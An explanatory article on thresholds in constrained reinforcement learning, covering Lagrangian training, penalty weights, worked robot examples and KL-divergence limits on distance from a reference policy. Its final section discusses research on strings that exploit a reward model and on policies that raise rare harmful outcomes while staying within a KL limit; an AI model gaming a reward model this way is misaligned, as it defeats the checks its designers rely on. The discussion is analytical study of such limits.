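# Constraint thresholds and acceptable deviation in safe reinforcement learning

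## What is a behavioural preference, and how does it become a constraint?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to train a decision-making system by trial and error while keeping its behaviour within acceptable bounds. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found four uses of the term in the literature: consistent performance, respect for constraints, an objective that matches what people want, and a mechanism for human intervention. Thresholds belong to the work on constraints. A designer has a preference about how the system should behave, chooses a number that measures departures from it, and sets a maximum for that number. This maximum is the threshold, the most deviation the designer will accept.

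### Reinforcement learning in brief

In reinforcement learning (RL), a learner called the agent interacts with an environment in steps. At each step, the agent observes the environment's state (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it to increase total reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a single delivery.

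The method suits problems where the goal is obvious but the way to reach it is not. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give chess as an example.

Most formulations count near rewards for more than distant ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, does this: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%. The quantity that training tries to raise is the expected discounted total,

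J_R(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where E is an average over chance events in the environment and over the policy's own random choices. Ordinary RL looks for the policy with the highest J_R and for nothing else. If the designer cares about something and leaves it out of the reward, it has no influence on which policy comes out on top.

### From a preference to a constraint

One remedy is to write the preference down separately. *Multi-Preference Actor Critic* (Durugkar, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2019) defines a preference metric as a function that takes a policy and returns zero if the policy satisfies the preference perfectly, and a larger number the more the policy violates it. The designer then sets a threshold on the metric to limit how far the policy may stray. Safe-RL papers usually call the metric a cost. They calculate it, as J_C(π), by totalling a per-step cost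 function C(s,a) over time exactly as they total reward.

A problem with one reward to maximise and one or more costs to limit is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) In the notation of Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to

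maximise J_R(π) subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K,

where C_k is the k-th cost function and d_k its threshold. The thresholds come from outside the mathematics. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe each one as "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that somebody has to pick.

RL researchers usually credit the framework to Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, a book about controllers with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost and keeps the others below set limits through inequality constraints. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had already maximised an average reward under a hard limit on an average cost, with computer and communication networks in mind.

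A policy that meets every threshold is feasible, and the feasible policies together form the feasible set. Tightening a threshold can shrink this set but never enlarge it. The set can become empty, for instance when two preferences contradict each other. A constraint is binding if the best feasible policy sits exactly at its threshold and loosening that threshold would raise reward. A constraint that isn't binding doesn't change which policy is best.

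### Why the best feasible policy may have to randomise

Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 but crosses a flower bed, which incurs a cost of 1. The long route earns 6 and incurs no cost. The designer sets a threshold of 0.1 on the expected cost per trip. Always taking the short route is therefore infeasible, while always taking the long route is feasible and earns 6. The best feasible policy takes the short route on a random tenth of trips. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1 and its expected reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which no feasible deterministic policy matches. The constraint binds because raising the threshold to 0.2 would increase the best expected reward to 6.8.

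Beutler and Ross proved a general version for a single constraint. Under their assumptions, if at least one policy satisfies the constraint, the best such policy is either deterministic or flips a biased coin at every step to choose between two deterministic policies.

Under a constraint, the best policy can also depend on where episodes start, whereas an ordinary decision process has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting point. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), gives a two-state example. The agent starts on the left or the right. Moving from left to right earns 1 on the main objective but loses 1 on a second score, whose expected total must not fall below zero. Starting on the right earns 1 on both. If only the first step counts, an agent that starts on the left 80% of the time should stay there with probability 0.75. If it starts there only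 60% of the time, it should stay with probability one third. The limit applies to an average over starting points, so gains on the second score from starting on the right can offset losses from starting on the left.

Designers may not want this randomness. According to the same post, a website that randomly decides what each customer sees will face questions about accountability and explanation, and autonomous driving has the same difficulty. But with a deterministic policy, the delivery robot drops from 6.4 to 6. Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the thresholds is also NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for large problems. If policies may randomise and all the costs share one discount factor, the check becomes a linear programming problem, which is far easier.

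### Four kinds of preference metric

A constraint can limit how often a forbidden event happens. Roy and colleagues, working on video game characters, trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a visible marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding an empty energy supply 99% of the time. As limits on violations, these are thresholds of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.01. The cost function is an indicator, equal to 1 on a step where the event happens and 0 otherwise. Its discounted total equals the event's probability, with earlier steps counting for more, multiplied by the sum of the discount weights. That sum is about 100 for γ = 0.99 and long episodes, so a 1% limit corresponds to d = 1. In practice, Roy and colleagues skip the discounting and measure the share of steps in each batch of experience on which the event happens. This threshold is easy to interpret,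 but the event will occur at the stated rate only if the constraint binds and training finds a feasible policy.

A constraint can limit an **accumulated cost**. In an example from Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, an electric car must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The cost at each step is the energy consumed, and the threshold is the charge available. Ray and colleagues used the same kind of metric in their simulated robot tasks, where each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1 and the threshold applies to the expected sum over an episode. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, limiting that sum to 10 also limits the violation rate per step to 1%. The two limits can differ when episodes vary in length, since a robot that finishes in half the time can have the same total at double the rate. The violation rate per episode is a third measure, so anyone who quotes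 a rate needs to say whether it is a share of steps or of episodes.

**Distance from a reference policy.** Sometimes the designer can show the desired behaviour more easily than describe it. For the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, Durugkar and colleagues recorded six episodes from a single non-expert player, trained a network to imitate that player, and limited how far the agent's policy could move from the imitation. They also measured distance from two other reference policies. Staying close to a policy that picks every action with equal probability keeps some randomness in the agent's behaviour, and staying close to an earlier version of the agent discourages abrupt changes.

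Designers can learn a cost from human judgements when a simple counter can't detect the unwanted behaviour, such as a rude or dangerous reply from a chatbot. They ask people to read pairs of replies and mark the worse one, train a cost model to predict those judgements, and set a threshold on the model's average score. Ray and colleagues argue that techniques for learning rewards from human data carry over directly to learning costs. They also conjecture that learned costs will transfer between tasks better than learned rewards, since a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

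Safety limits and style limits take the same form. In the game task, walking into lava and looking away from the marker are each expressed as a cost function and a threshold, and the algorithm treats them identically. Most research on CMDPs has been about safety, but Roy and colleagues aimed to show that the framework is just as useful for specifying an agent's style of behaviour. The designer has to account for how serious each violation is when choosing d_k.

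### Measuring distance between policies

A limit on distance from a reference policy needs a definition of distance. Two are common, and an appendix to *Dynamics and Inference for Voter Model Processes* (2022) has both in their usual form. For probability distributions p and q over a finite set of actions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

TV(p,q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The first is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is in nats when the logarithm is natural. The second is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

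Suppose a driving policy can either brake or accelerate in some state. The reference policy q brakes with probability 0.9 and accelerates with probability 0.1, while the trained policy p brakes with probability 0.7 and accelerates with probability 0.3. The total variation distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = −0.176 + 0.330, or about 0.15 nats. Swapping p and q gives about 0.12, so KL divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance in the strict sense.

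The two measures respond very differently to actions that were rare under the reference. In each row below the trained policy accelerates more often than the reference by the same 0.2:

| Reference probability of accelerating | Trained probability of accelerating | Total variation distance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.2 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | infinite |

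For a given shift in probability towards an action, total variation distance is the same however likely the action was under the reference policy. KL divergence rises steeply as the reference probability shrinks, and it is infinite if the trained policy does something the reference never does. A KL limit therefore lets a policy shift a fair amount of probability among actions the demonstrator often took, but very little towards actions the demonstrator almost never took. Both measures describe a single state, and the metric for a whole policy is an average over states.

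### Thresholds and penalty weights

The older way to discourage a behaviour is to multiply its cost by a fixed penalty weight w and subtract the result from the reward, so that training maximises J_R(π) − w·J_C(π). OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the robot tasks used by Ray and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. The penalty weight is the size of the fine, which the designer has to choose. If the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate as a threshold, training adjusts the fine, now called a Lagrange multiplier, until the car meets that threshold.

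A fine sets an exchange rate between collisions and money, and its effect depends on everything else in the reward. Suppose a trip earns 20 and reckless driving allows five extra trips for each collision it causes. Recklessness then earns an extra 100 per collision, so a fine of 120 deters it. If the fare rises to 30, recklessness earns an extra 150 and the same fine no longer works. A limit of one collision per 10,000 trips means the same thing at either fare. Ray and colleagues note more generally that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty weight before training, so designers who use weights have to search for them.

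For some problems, no penalty weight makes the behaviour the designer wants better than every alternative. With a penalty weight of w, the delivery robot's short route is worth 10 − w and its long route is worth 6. The robot should always take the short route if w is below 4 and always take the long route if w is above 4. At exactly 4, every mixture of the two routes is worth the same, so the one-in-ten mixture that the designer wanted is no better than any other.

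Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example where no penalty weight recovers the constrained solution, even as one of several tied minima. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0° and 90°, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, and the solution is x = 30°. If a penalty replaces the constraint, the objective becomes cos x + c·sin x. Its minimum is at 90°, which breaks the limit, when c is below 1, and at 0° when c is above 1. At 0°, sin x is well below the limit, but cos x is higher than at 30°. When c = 1, the two endpoints tie, and 30° is still not a minimum. This happens because of the shape of the trade-off curve, and one can't rule out the same shape in problems that involve neural networks.

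Ramirez and colleagues also object to penalty weights on grounds of accountability. Others can check whether a trained model meets a stated limit, and they can see when the limit is relaxed. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues limit their case to non-negotiable requirements, and they accept that a penalty may be better for a soft preference or for one objective among several. Many preferences about style are probably soft. A game character that looks at the marker 88% of the time has hardly failed, and a designer who would happily trade the missing 2% for a faster route already has some idea of how much one is worth relative to the other.

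## What does the threshold do while the policy is being trained?

Most training methods turn the threshold back into a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Throughout training, they raise λ when the measured cost is above the threshold and lower it when the cost is below. This is usually called Lagrangian relaxation.

### Deriving the multiplier update

For a single cost with threshold d, the Lagrangian is

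L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0.

The term in brackets is the policy's excess cost, which is positive when the policy is over its limit and negative when it is under. Suppose an opponent picks λ after seeing the policy, to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over its limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is under its limit, a positive λ would only increase L, so the opponent picks zero and L equals J_R(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy.

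Training algorithms reverse the order by fixing λ first and then looking for the best policy at that λ. The term λd is then constant, which leaves an ordinary RL problem with reward R − λC that any standard algorithm can work on. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at a given λ. It is at least the reward of the best feasible policy, because that policy's cost is within the threshold and so the penalty term can't reduce its L below its reward. Each g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and the minimum of g is the tightest of these bounds.

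In a CMDP the bound is exact. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses this result, which comes from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Proofs of such results usually assume Slater's condition, a standard tool in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, which here means that at least one policy stays strictly below every threshold. The result also depends on allowing randomised policies. The cosine problem that Ramirez and colleagues used to argue against penalty weights has no such guarantee, because its answer must be one fixed angle. If a coin flip between 0° and 90° were allowed, the average sine and average cosine would both be 0.5, and that cosine is well below the 0.87 at 30°.

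To find the lowest point of g, differentiate L with respect to λ. The result is −(J_C(π) − d), so a small step downhill gives

λ ← max( 0, λ + η( J_C(π) − d ) ),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises in proportion to the excess, falls in proportion to the slack and never goes below zero. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. Average the recorded costs to estimate J_C.
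3. Update λ.
4. Improve the policy on the reward R − λC.

With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and update. The threshold doesn't appear in the fourth step, so it affects the policy only by changing λ.

Many implementations train two networks, called critics, one to predict total future reward and the other to predict total future cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement and notes that soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm, adjusts a multiplier in the same way to control how random the policy is.

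### A worked run

Take the delivery robot again, with its short route (reward 10, cost 1) and its long route (reward 6, no cost). If the robot takes the short route on a share p of its trips, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is p. For any threshold d between 0 and 1, the best feasible policy has p = d and earns 6 + 4d. The Lagrangian is

L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − d) = 6 + λd + (4 − λ)p.

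If λ is below 4, L is highest at p = 1, so g(λ) = 10 − λ(1 − d). If λ is above 4, L is highest at p = 0, so g(λ) = 6 + λd. With d = 0.1, g falls from 10 at λ = 0 to 6.4 at λ = 4, then rises to 6.6 at λ = 6. The minimum of 6.4 is the reward of the best feasible policy, and it occurs at the only penalty weight where the two routes have the same L.

The multiplier now changes during training, starting at λ = 0 with η = 1, and the robot takes whichever route is worth more at the current λ (the long one if they tie). It takes the short route in the first five batches, and each batch adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the multiplier, which reaches 4.5. The robot then switches to the long route, and λ drops by 0.1 per batch to 3.9. One batch on the short route raises it to 4.8, nine batches on the long route bring it back to 3.9, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle, the robot takes the short route a tenth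 of the time and earns 6.4 on average.

In that run, the robot never mixes its routes within a batch the way the best policy does. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found the same behaviour in a patrol problem. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and earns reward for time spent at a place between them. It has two possible moves at every step, and choosing between them with a fair coin toss solves the problem. But an agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the scores for the three places will either stay in one region permanently or return to the middle as often as it can, depending on the weights. If all three weights are equal, every policy gets the same total, so the sum can't be used to choose between policies.

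Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an agent whose multipliers keep updating while it acts will meet its requirements in the long-run average, and that its reward falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to η. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy frozen at some moment during training, so they give the multipliers to the policy as extra inputs and keep updating them after training ends. Someone who saves the last network and discards the multiplier might get the robot that always takes the short route. Real policies change more gradually than this robot's, and some settle, but the multiplier and the policy can oscillate for a long time unless something damps them.

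### The multiplier as a price

The robot's best feasible reward is 6 + 4d, so loosening the threshold d by 0.01 adds 0.04 to the reward per trip. The multiplier, 4, is the reward gained per unit of extra permitted cost. Economists call this a shadow price, and *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a set of university notes, derives the general rule that the derivative of the best value with respect to a limit equals that limit's multiplier.

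With only two routes the price is 4 at every threshold between 0 and 1. Add a third route that clips the corner of the flower bed, earns 8 and has a cost of 0.2, and the price depends on where the threshold is:

| Threshold d | Best feasible policy | Expected reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Long route on half of trips, corner on half | 7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Corner on 62.5% of trips, short route on 37.5% | 8.75 | 2.5 |
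| 1.5 | Short route on every trip | 10 | 0 |

At d = 0.1, the robot would use any extra allowance to swap long trips for corner trips, and each swap adds 2 to the reward and 0.2 to the cost. At d = 0.5, it has already made all those swaps, and the next best use of the allowance adds 2 to the reward and 0.8 to the cost. A fixed penalty weight between 2.5 and 10 would send the robot over the corner every time, at a cost of 0.2. Except at exact ties, fixed weights can only produce costs of 0, 0.2 or 1 in this example.

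The multiplier is in units of reward per unit of cost, so doubling every reward doubles the multiplier and leaves the best policy alone.

Ramirez and colleagues compared a fixed penalty (η = 0) with an updated multiplier on a small classification task. Their model had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the model within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. The five smallest step sizes failed because the multiplier grew too slowly for the model to reach the target before training ended. At the target, the model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In another task, which required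 removing half of a network's parameters, finding an adequate weight took seven complete training runs.

### Training spends the allowance

When a threshold in a CMDP is binding, the best feasible policy uses the whole allowance, because leaving any of it unused would give up reward. This property is called complementary slackness. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes a version for CMDPs, in which either the multiplier is zero at the optimum or the policy meets the constraint exactly. A designer should therefore expect a binding 1% limit to produce a rate of 1% rather than one far below it.

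Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran an experiment where this is visible. They trained six simulated robots to move while limiting average motor torque to 25%, with the aim of making the motors last longer. They compared a learned multiplier with several fixed penalty weights. Average torque at the end of training was as follows:

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Learned multiplier |
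|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 32.8% | 2.4% | 24.0% |
| Walker | 24.6% | 13.6% | 17.8% | 25.2% |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 15.7% | 14.3% | 26.0% |
| Humanoid | 28.6% | 28.5% | 30.5% | 24.3% |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 26.7% |
| Ant | 36.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 15.2% |

With the learned multiplier, five robots finished within two percentage points of the limit. Three of those were slightly over it, which Tessler and colleagues call near feasible. The search over fixed weights was coarse, with only three values, including 0.00001, which the table omits. These weights gave torques of either 17.8% or less, or 28.1% or more. A weight of 0.1 was more than enough for the hopper but far too little for the swimmer.

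Both the ant and the walker earned less reward with a penalty than without one. The ant finished ten points under its torque limit and earned 1,032, compared with 1,313 at 36.7% torque without a penalty. Training probably missed a feasible policy that used more torque and earned more. The walker didn't need the constraint, since it used 24.6% torque and earned 3,364 without a penalty. With the learned multiplier, it finished slightly above the limit and earned 592.

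The convergence theorem in the same paper allows for such results. It requires the multiplier to change much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each value of the multiplier. It also assumes that any policy at which gradient descent on the cost could converge is feasible. Under those conditions, training converges to a feasible policy, which may be far from the best one.

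### Slack, tight and impossible thresholds

If the delivery robot's threshold is 1.5, even constant use of the short route stays below it. Each batch lowers the multiplier until it reaches zero, and from then on training proceeds as if there were no threshold. The designer can see this from the multiplier without a second training run.

Suppose instead that gardeners extend the flower bed, so that every route now has a cost of at least 0.2, while the threshold remains 0.1. The cost then exceeds the threshold by at least 0.1 in every batch, so the multiplier grows without limit. The penalty eventually far outweighs the reward, and the robot takes the route with the lowest cost even if another earns far more reward for slightly more cost. Ramirez and colleagues mention this endless growth as a useful sign that a constraint can't be satisfied.

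Programmers often cap the multiplier to stop the penalty from outweighing the reward. Tessler and colleagues point out that the constraint is then only a penalty whose maximum weight is the cap. Choosing the cap also brings back some of the tuning that thresholds were meant to avoid. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and set the cap at the largest value up to which the average return stayed above 75% of its unpenalised level. At deployment, on the same tasks as in training, the multiplier kept updating from one episode to the next. On average, it peaked at between a quarter and a half of the cap within roughly the first ten episodes, then declined slowly.

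A lemma in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) limits how large the optimal multiplier can be when the threshold is feasible but tight. If a policy is under the threshold by a margin δ, the optimal multiplier is at most the reward that policy gives up, compared with the best feasible policy, divided by δ. For the original robot at d = 0.1, the long route has a margin of 0.1 and gives up 0.4, so the bound is 4, which is the multiplier's true value. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the multiplier can't exceed 1/δ, which is 100 for a margin of 0.01. If no policy has any margin, the lemma gives no bound. The multiplier may still be small when the margin is small or zero, but the lemma no longer rules out a very large one.

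A tight threshold can make the trained policy perform worse. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots to cope with an attacker who tampers with their sensor readings. Their threshold was the largest share of its return that a policy might lose under attack, and they tested 10%, 20% and 50%. With one of their methods, the half-cheetah's return under attack was 4,680 at a threshold of 20% but only 888 at 10%. A loose threshold could also lower the return. With another method, the walker's fell from 4,858 at 10% to 1,679 at 50%. Andam and colleagues found that 20% gave the most consistent results overall. Their algorithm limits an estimated upper bound on the loss rather than the loss itself, so a 10% threshold can be much stricter than a 10% limit on the actual loss.

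### Multi-Preference Actor Critic

Durugkar and colleagues applied the same machinery to preferences about style and imitation in 2019. Their starting point was that a designer may have several kinds of guidance to offer, such as demonstrations and a wish for cautious updates, and that weighting them by hand is difficult. The right weights may also change as the agent improves. They therefore gave each preference metric c_k its own threshold l_k and trained with the loss

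−A(s,a) + Σ λ_k( d_k(π,s,a) − l_k ).

A is the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state, and d_k is the contribution of one state and action to the metric c_k. The policy network (the actor) minimises this loss, and each preference has its own critic and its own multiplier. They tested four preferences:

| Preference | Metric | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
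| Entropy (stay random) | KL divergence from a policy that picks all actions equally often | 2 in the small control task, 1.5 in Atari games |
| Conservative updates | KL divergence from a slowly updated copy of the agent's own policy | 0.03 |
| Behaviour cloning | KL divergence from a network trained to imitate demonstrations | 0.1 |
| GAIL | −log π(a\|s) multiplied by an imitation advantage | 0.1 |

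Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the agent's actions from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for actions that resemble the demonstrator's. The conservative limit restricts how fast the agent changes more than how far, because the copy follows the agent and small changes can add up to any distance over time. The KL thresholds are in nats, and even 0.1 allows a noticeable shift in behaviour.

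The control task was Pendulum, in which the agent swings a pole upright and keeps it there. (The appendix gives settings for Acrobot, a similar task that doesn't appear in the experiments, so these are presumably the Pendulum settings under the wrong name.) Demonstrations came from an agent that had already learned the task. Averaged over ten runs, agents with either imitation preference learned faster than A2C, the standard actor-critic algorithm the method builds on. So did agents with only the entropy or conservative preference, although A2C already has an entropy bonus.

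All four multipliers started at zero. Those for behaviour cloning and conservative updates rose quickly to values that Durugkar and colleagues considered sufficient to hold the metrics to their thresholds. The entropy multiplier stayed at zero. The GAIL multiplier rose steadily and eventually exceeded the one for behaviour cloning. Durugkar and colleagues found this pattern sensible because, in their view, direct imitation matters most early in training and GAIL refines the policy later.

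### Did the policies respect the constraints?

According to the paper's abstract, the experiments verify that they did. But Durugkar and colleagues plotted scores and, for Pendulum, multipliers. They didn't plot or tabulate any of the four metrics against its threshold, the comparison needed to check this claim.

The multipliers do give indirect evidence of whether the constraints were met during training. A multiplier that starts at zero and never returns there equals the step size times the total excess so far, so its slope shows whether the metric is currently above or below its threshold. An entropy multiplier of zero is consistent with a policy that stayed within its entropy limit. If the behaviour-cloning and conservative multipliers levelled off after their early rise, their metrics were by then equal to their thresholds on average. The GAIL multiplier climbed steadily, which under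 the update rule means that the measured value kept exceeding 0.1, so at least one of the four constraints was apparently not met.

The entropy result is also weaker than it looks. With n actions, the KL divergence from a uniform policy is at most ln n, which it reaches when the policy always picks the same action. The usual version of the Atari game Breakout has four actions, so the maximum is 1.39 and a limit of 1.5 permits every possible policy. The limit of 2 in the control task would also permit every policy if the task had seven actions or fewer.

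Nor is the GAIL term the kind of quantity that a threshold needs. By Durugkar and colleagues' own definition a preference metric is never negative, and KL divergence never is. The GAIL term multiplies −log π(a|s), which is positive or zero for a finite set of actions, by an advantage, which can have either sign. Suppose the policy picks one action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and the imitation advantages are 0.1 and −0.9, so that they average zero under the policy as exact advantages must. The average GAIL term is then

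0.9 × 0.105 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.303 × (−0.9) ≈ −0.20.

If the signs of the advantages are reversed, the average GAIL term becomes +0.20. A policy that picks all actions equally often has the same −log π for each of them, so its average GAIL term is exactly zero however little it resembles the demonstrator. The term makes sense as a training loss, because reducing it on sampled actions makes the demonstrator-like ones more probable. But its value doesn't measure how far the policy has strayed from the demonstrator, and it isn't clear what a limit of 0.1 permits. The rising multiplier shows that GAIL's weight in the loss kept increasing, but it may be little evidence of whether imitation got better or worse.

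The scores tell us whether the preferences helped the agent, which is a separate matter from whether it obeyed them. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with the six episodes of human play learned faster than agents without. Durugkar and colleagues also ran seven Atari games with no demonstrations, using only the entropy and conservative preferences, and compared average scores with A2C and with published results for PPO, another standard algorithm:

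| Game | Multi-Preference Actor Critic | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,495 | 1,686 | 2,097 |
| Beam Rider | 3,157 | 3,032 | 1,590 |
| Breakout | 327 | 303 | 275 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| Seaquest | 908 | 1,714 | 1,205 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 745 | 943 |
| Qbert | 3,769 | 5,879 | 14,293 |

The method came first in three games, roughly tied in Pong, and came last in three, trailing by a wide margin in Qbert. Durugkar and colleagues call these results preliminary.

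They also warn that if the thresholds are too tight, the multipliers may grow until they dominate the loss, which occasionally happened in the Atari games with human demonstrations. The best policy may also lie outside the feasible set, because the preferences contradict each other or are poor guides to good play. Two limits that look harmless on their own can conflict. For example, if a demonstrator choosing between two actions picks the first 99% of the time, a behaviour-cloning limit of 0.1 nats requires the agent to pick that action at least 92% of the time, while an entropy limit of 0.1 nats allows at most 72%. No policy satisfies both, so at least one multiplier keeps growing for as long as training continues.

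## How far can behaviour move when its distance from a reference policy is limited?

Few people have an intuition for limits such as the 0.1 and 0.03 nats that Durugkar and colleagues set, so a designer who wants to know what a limit permits has to work out how probable a particular behaviour could become under it. The answer depends on how rare the behaviour was under the reference policy, and on whether the limit covers a single step or a whole episode.

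### From nats to probabilities

Pinsker's inequality gives the quickest conversion:

TV ≤ √( KL / 2 ).

Pinsker's inequality states that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to extend a result about total variation distance to limits on KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest change in any event's probability, so under a KL limit of 0.1 nats, no event's probability can differ from its value under the reference policy by more than √0.05 ≈ 0.22. For 0.03 nats, the figure is √0.015 ≈ 0.12. An event can be one action or a group of actions, such as every action that makes a car go faster.

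Pinsker's inequality gives a nearly exact bound for events with a probability near one half under the reference policy. With a limit of 0.1 nats, an action that the reference takes half the time can rise to 72%. The bound is much too loose for rare events, since under the same limit it implies only that a one-in-a-million action could rise to no more than about 22%. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules out any change in probability.

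### Rare events

To find the true ceiling for an event, sort all the actions into two outcomes, the event and everything else. Merging outcomes in this way can never increase KL divergence (the data-processing inequality), so a policy within the limit over all actions is also within it over these two. If the event has probability r under the reference, the highest probability p it can reach under a limit of d nats solves

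p ln( p / r ) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p) / (1 − r) ) = d.

A policy reaches this ceiling by raising the event to p and scaling everything else down in proportion. The equation has no neat solution, but a computer solves it at once:

| Probability under the reference | Ceiling at 0.03 nats | Ceiling at 0.1 nats | Ceiling at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 69% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 8.1% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.86% | 2.3% | 16% |
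| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.41% | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The ceilings in the bottom row are low in absolute terms but very high relative to the reference, because a limit of 0.1 nats allows a one-in-a-million action to become about 12,000 times as common. Suppose a car has 1,000 opportunities a day to mount the pavement. A reference driver who takes one in a million of them mounts the pavement about once in three years. A policy within 0.1 nats of that driver in every such situation could do it 12 times a day.

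When p is small but much larger than r, the left-hand side of the equation is roughly p ln(p/r), an approximation used in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). Because the reference probability r appears only inside a logarithm, the ceiling falls slowly as r shrinks, and only an r of exactly zero rules the action out. Reducing r from one in a million to one in a billion adds 6.9 to the logarithm and lowers the ceiling at 0.1 nats from 1.2% to 0.68%.

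Kwa and colleagues worked through an extreme case. They searched for strings of text that a reward model (a network trained to score responses as a person would) rated highly. Their best string had a probability of about e^−1340 under Llama 2-chat, a chatbot model. A policy that behaved like the chatbot in 99% of responses and produced this string in the other 1% would be

0.01 × ( ln 0.01 + 1,339.7 ) ≈ 13.35 nats

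away from it. By most standards that is a long way, and it would have bought very little, since the rewards they list put the gain in average score at about 0.02. But even for this string, which the chatbot would never produce by chance, a limit of 0.1 nats per response sets a ceiling of about one response in 13,000.

Whether such a ceiling is low enough depends on how bad the rare outcome is. Kwa and colleagues proved that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the reference, meaning that the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, then a policy can make its average arbitrarily large at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They were studying reward, but the theorem holds for any numerical quantity, including damage. The larger the possible damage, the less divergence a policy needs to raise the average by a given amount. Suppose the reference policy causes damage of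 at least t with probability 1/t². A policy can add at least 10 to the average damage by raising the chance of damage above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, which takes 0.082 nats. It can also do so by raising the chance of damage above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, which takes only 0.00015 nats.

If damage is light-tailed instead, limiting the distance from the reference policy also limits average damage. For example, if the chance of damage above t under the reference policy is e^−t, the average is 1, and no policy within 0.1 nats of the reference can raise it above about 1.52. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result on random text. This is mildly reassuring about those scores, but it isn't evidence about physical or financial damage, where heavy tails are common.

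### When the reference is uniform

Under the entropy preference, the reference policy picks every action equally often, so no action is rare unless there are very many. The danger is that the limit is too loose to have any effect. For example, a limit of 2 nats has no effect when there are fewer than eight actions.

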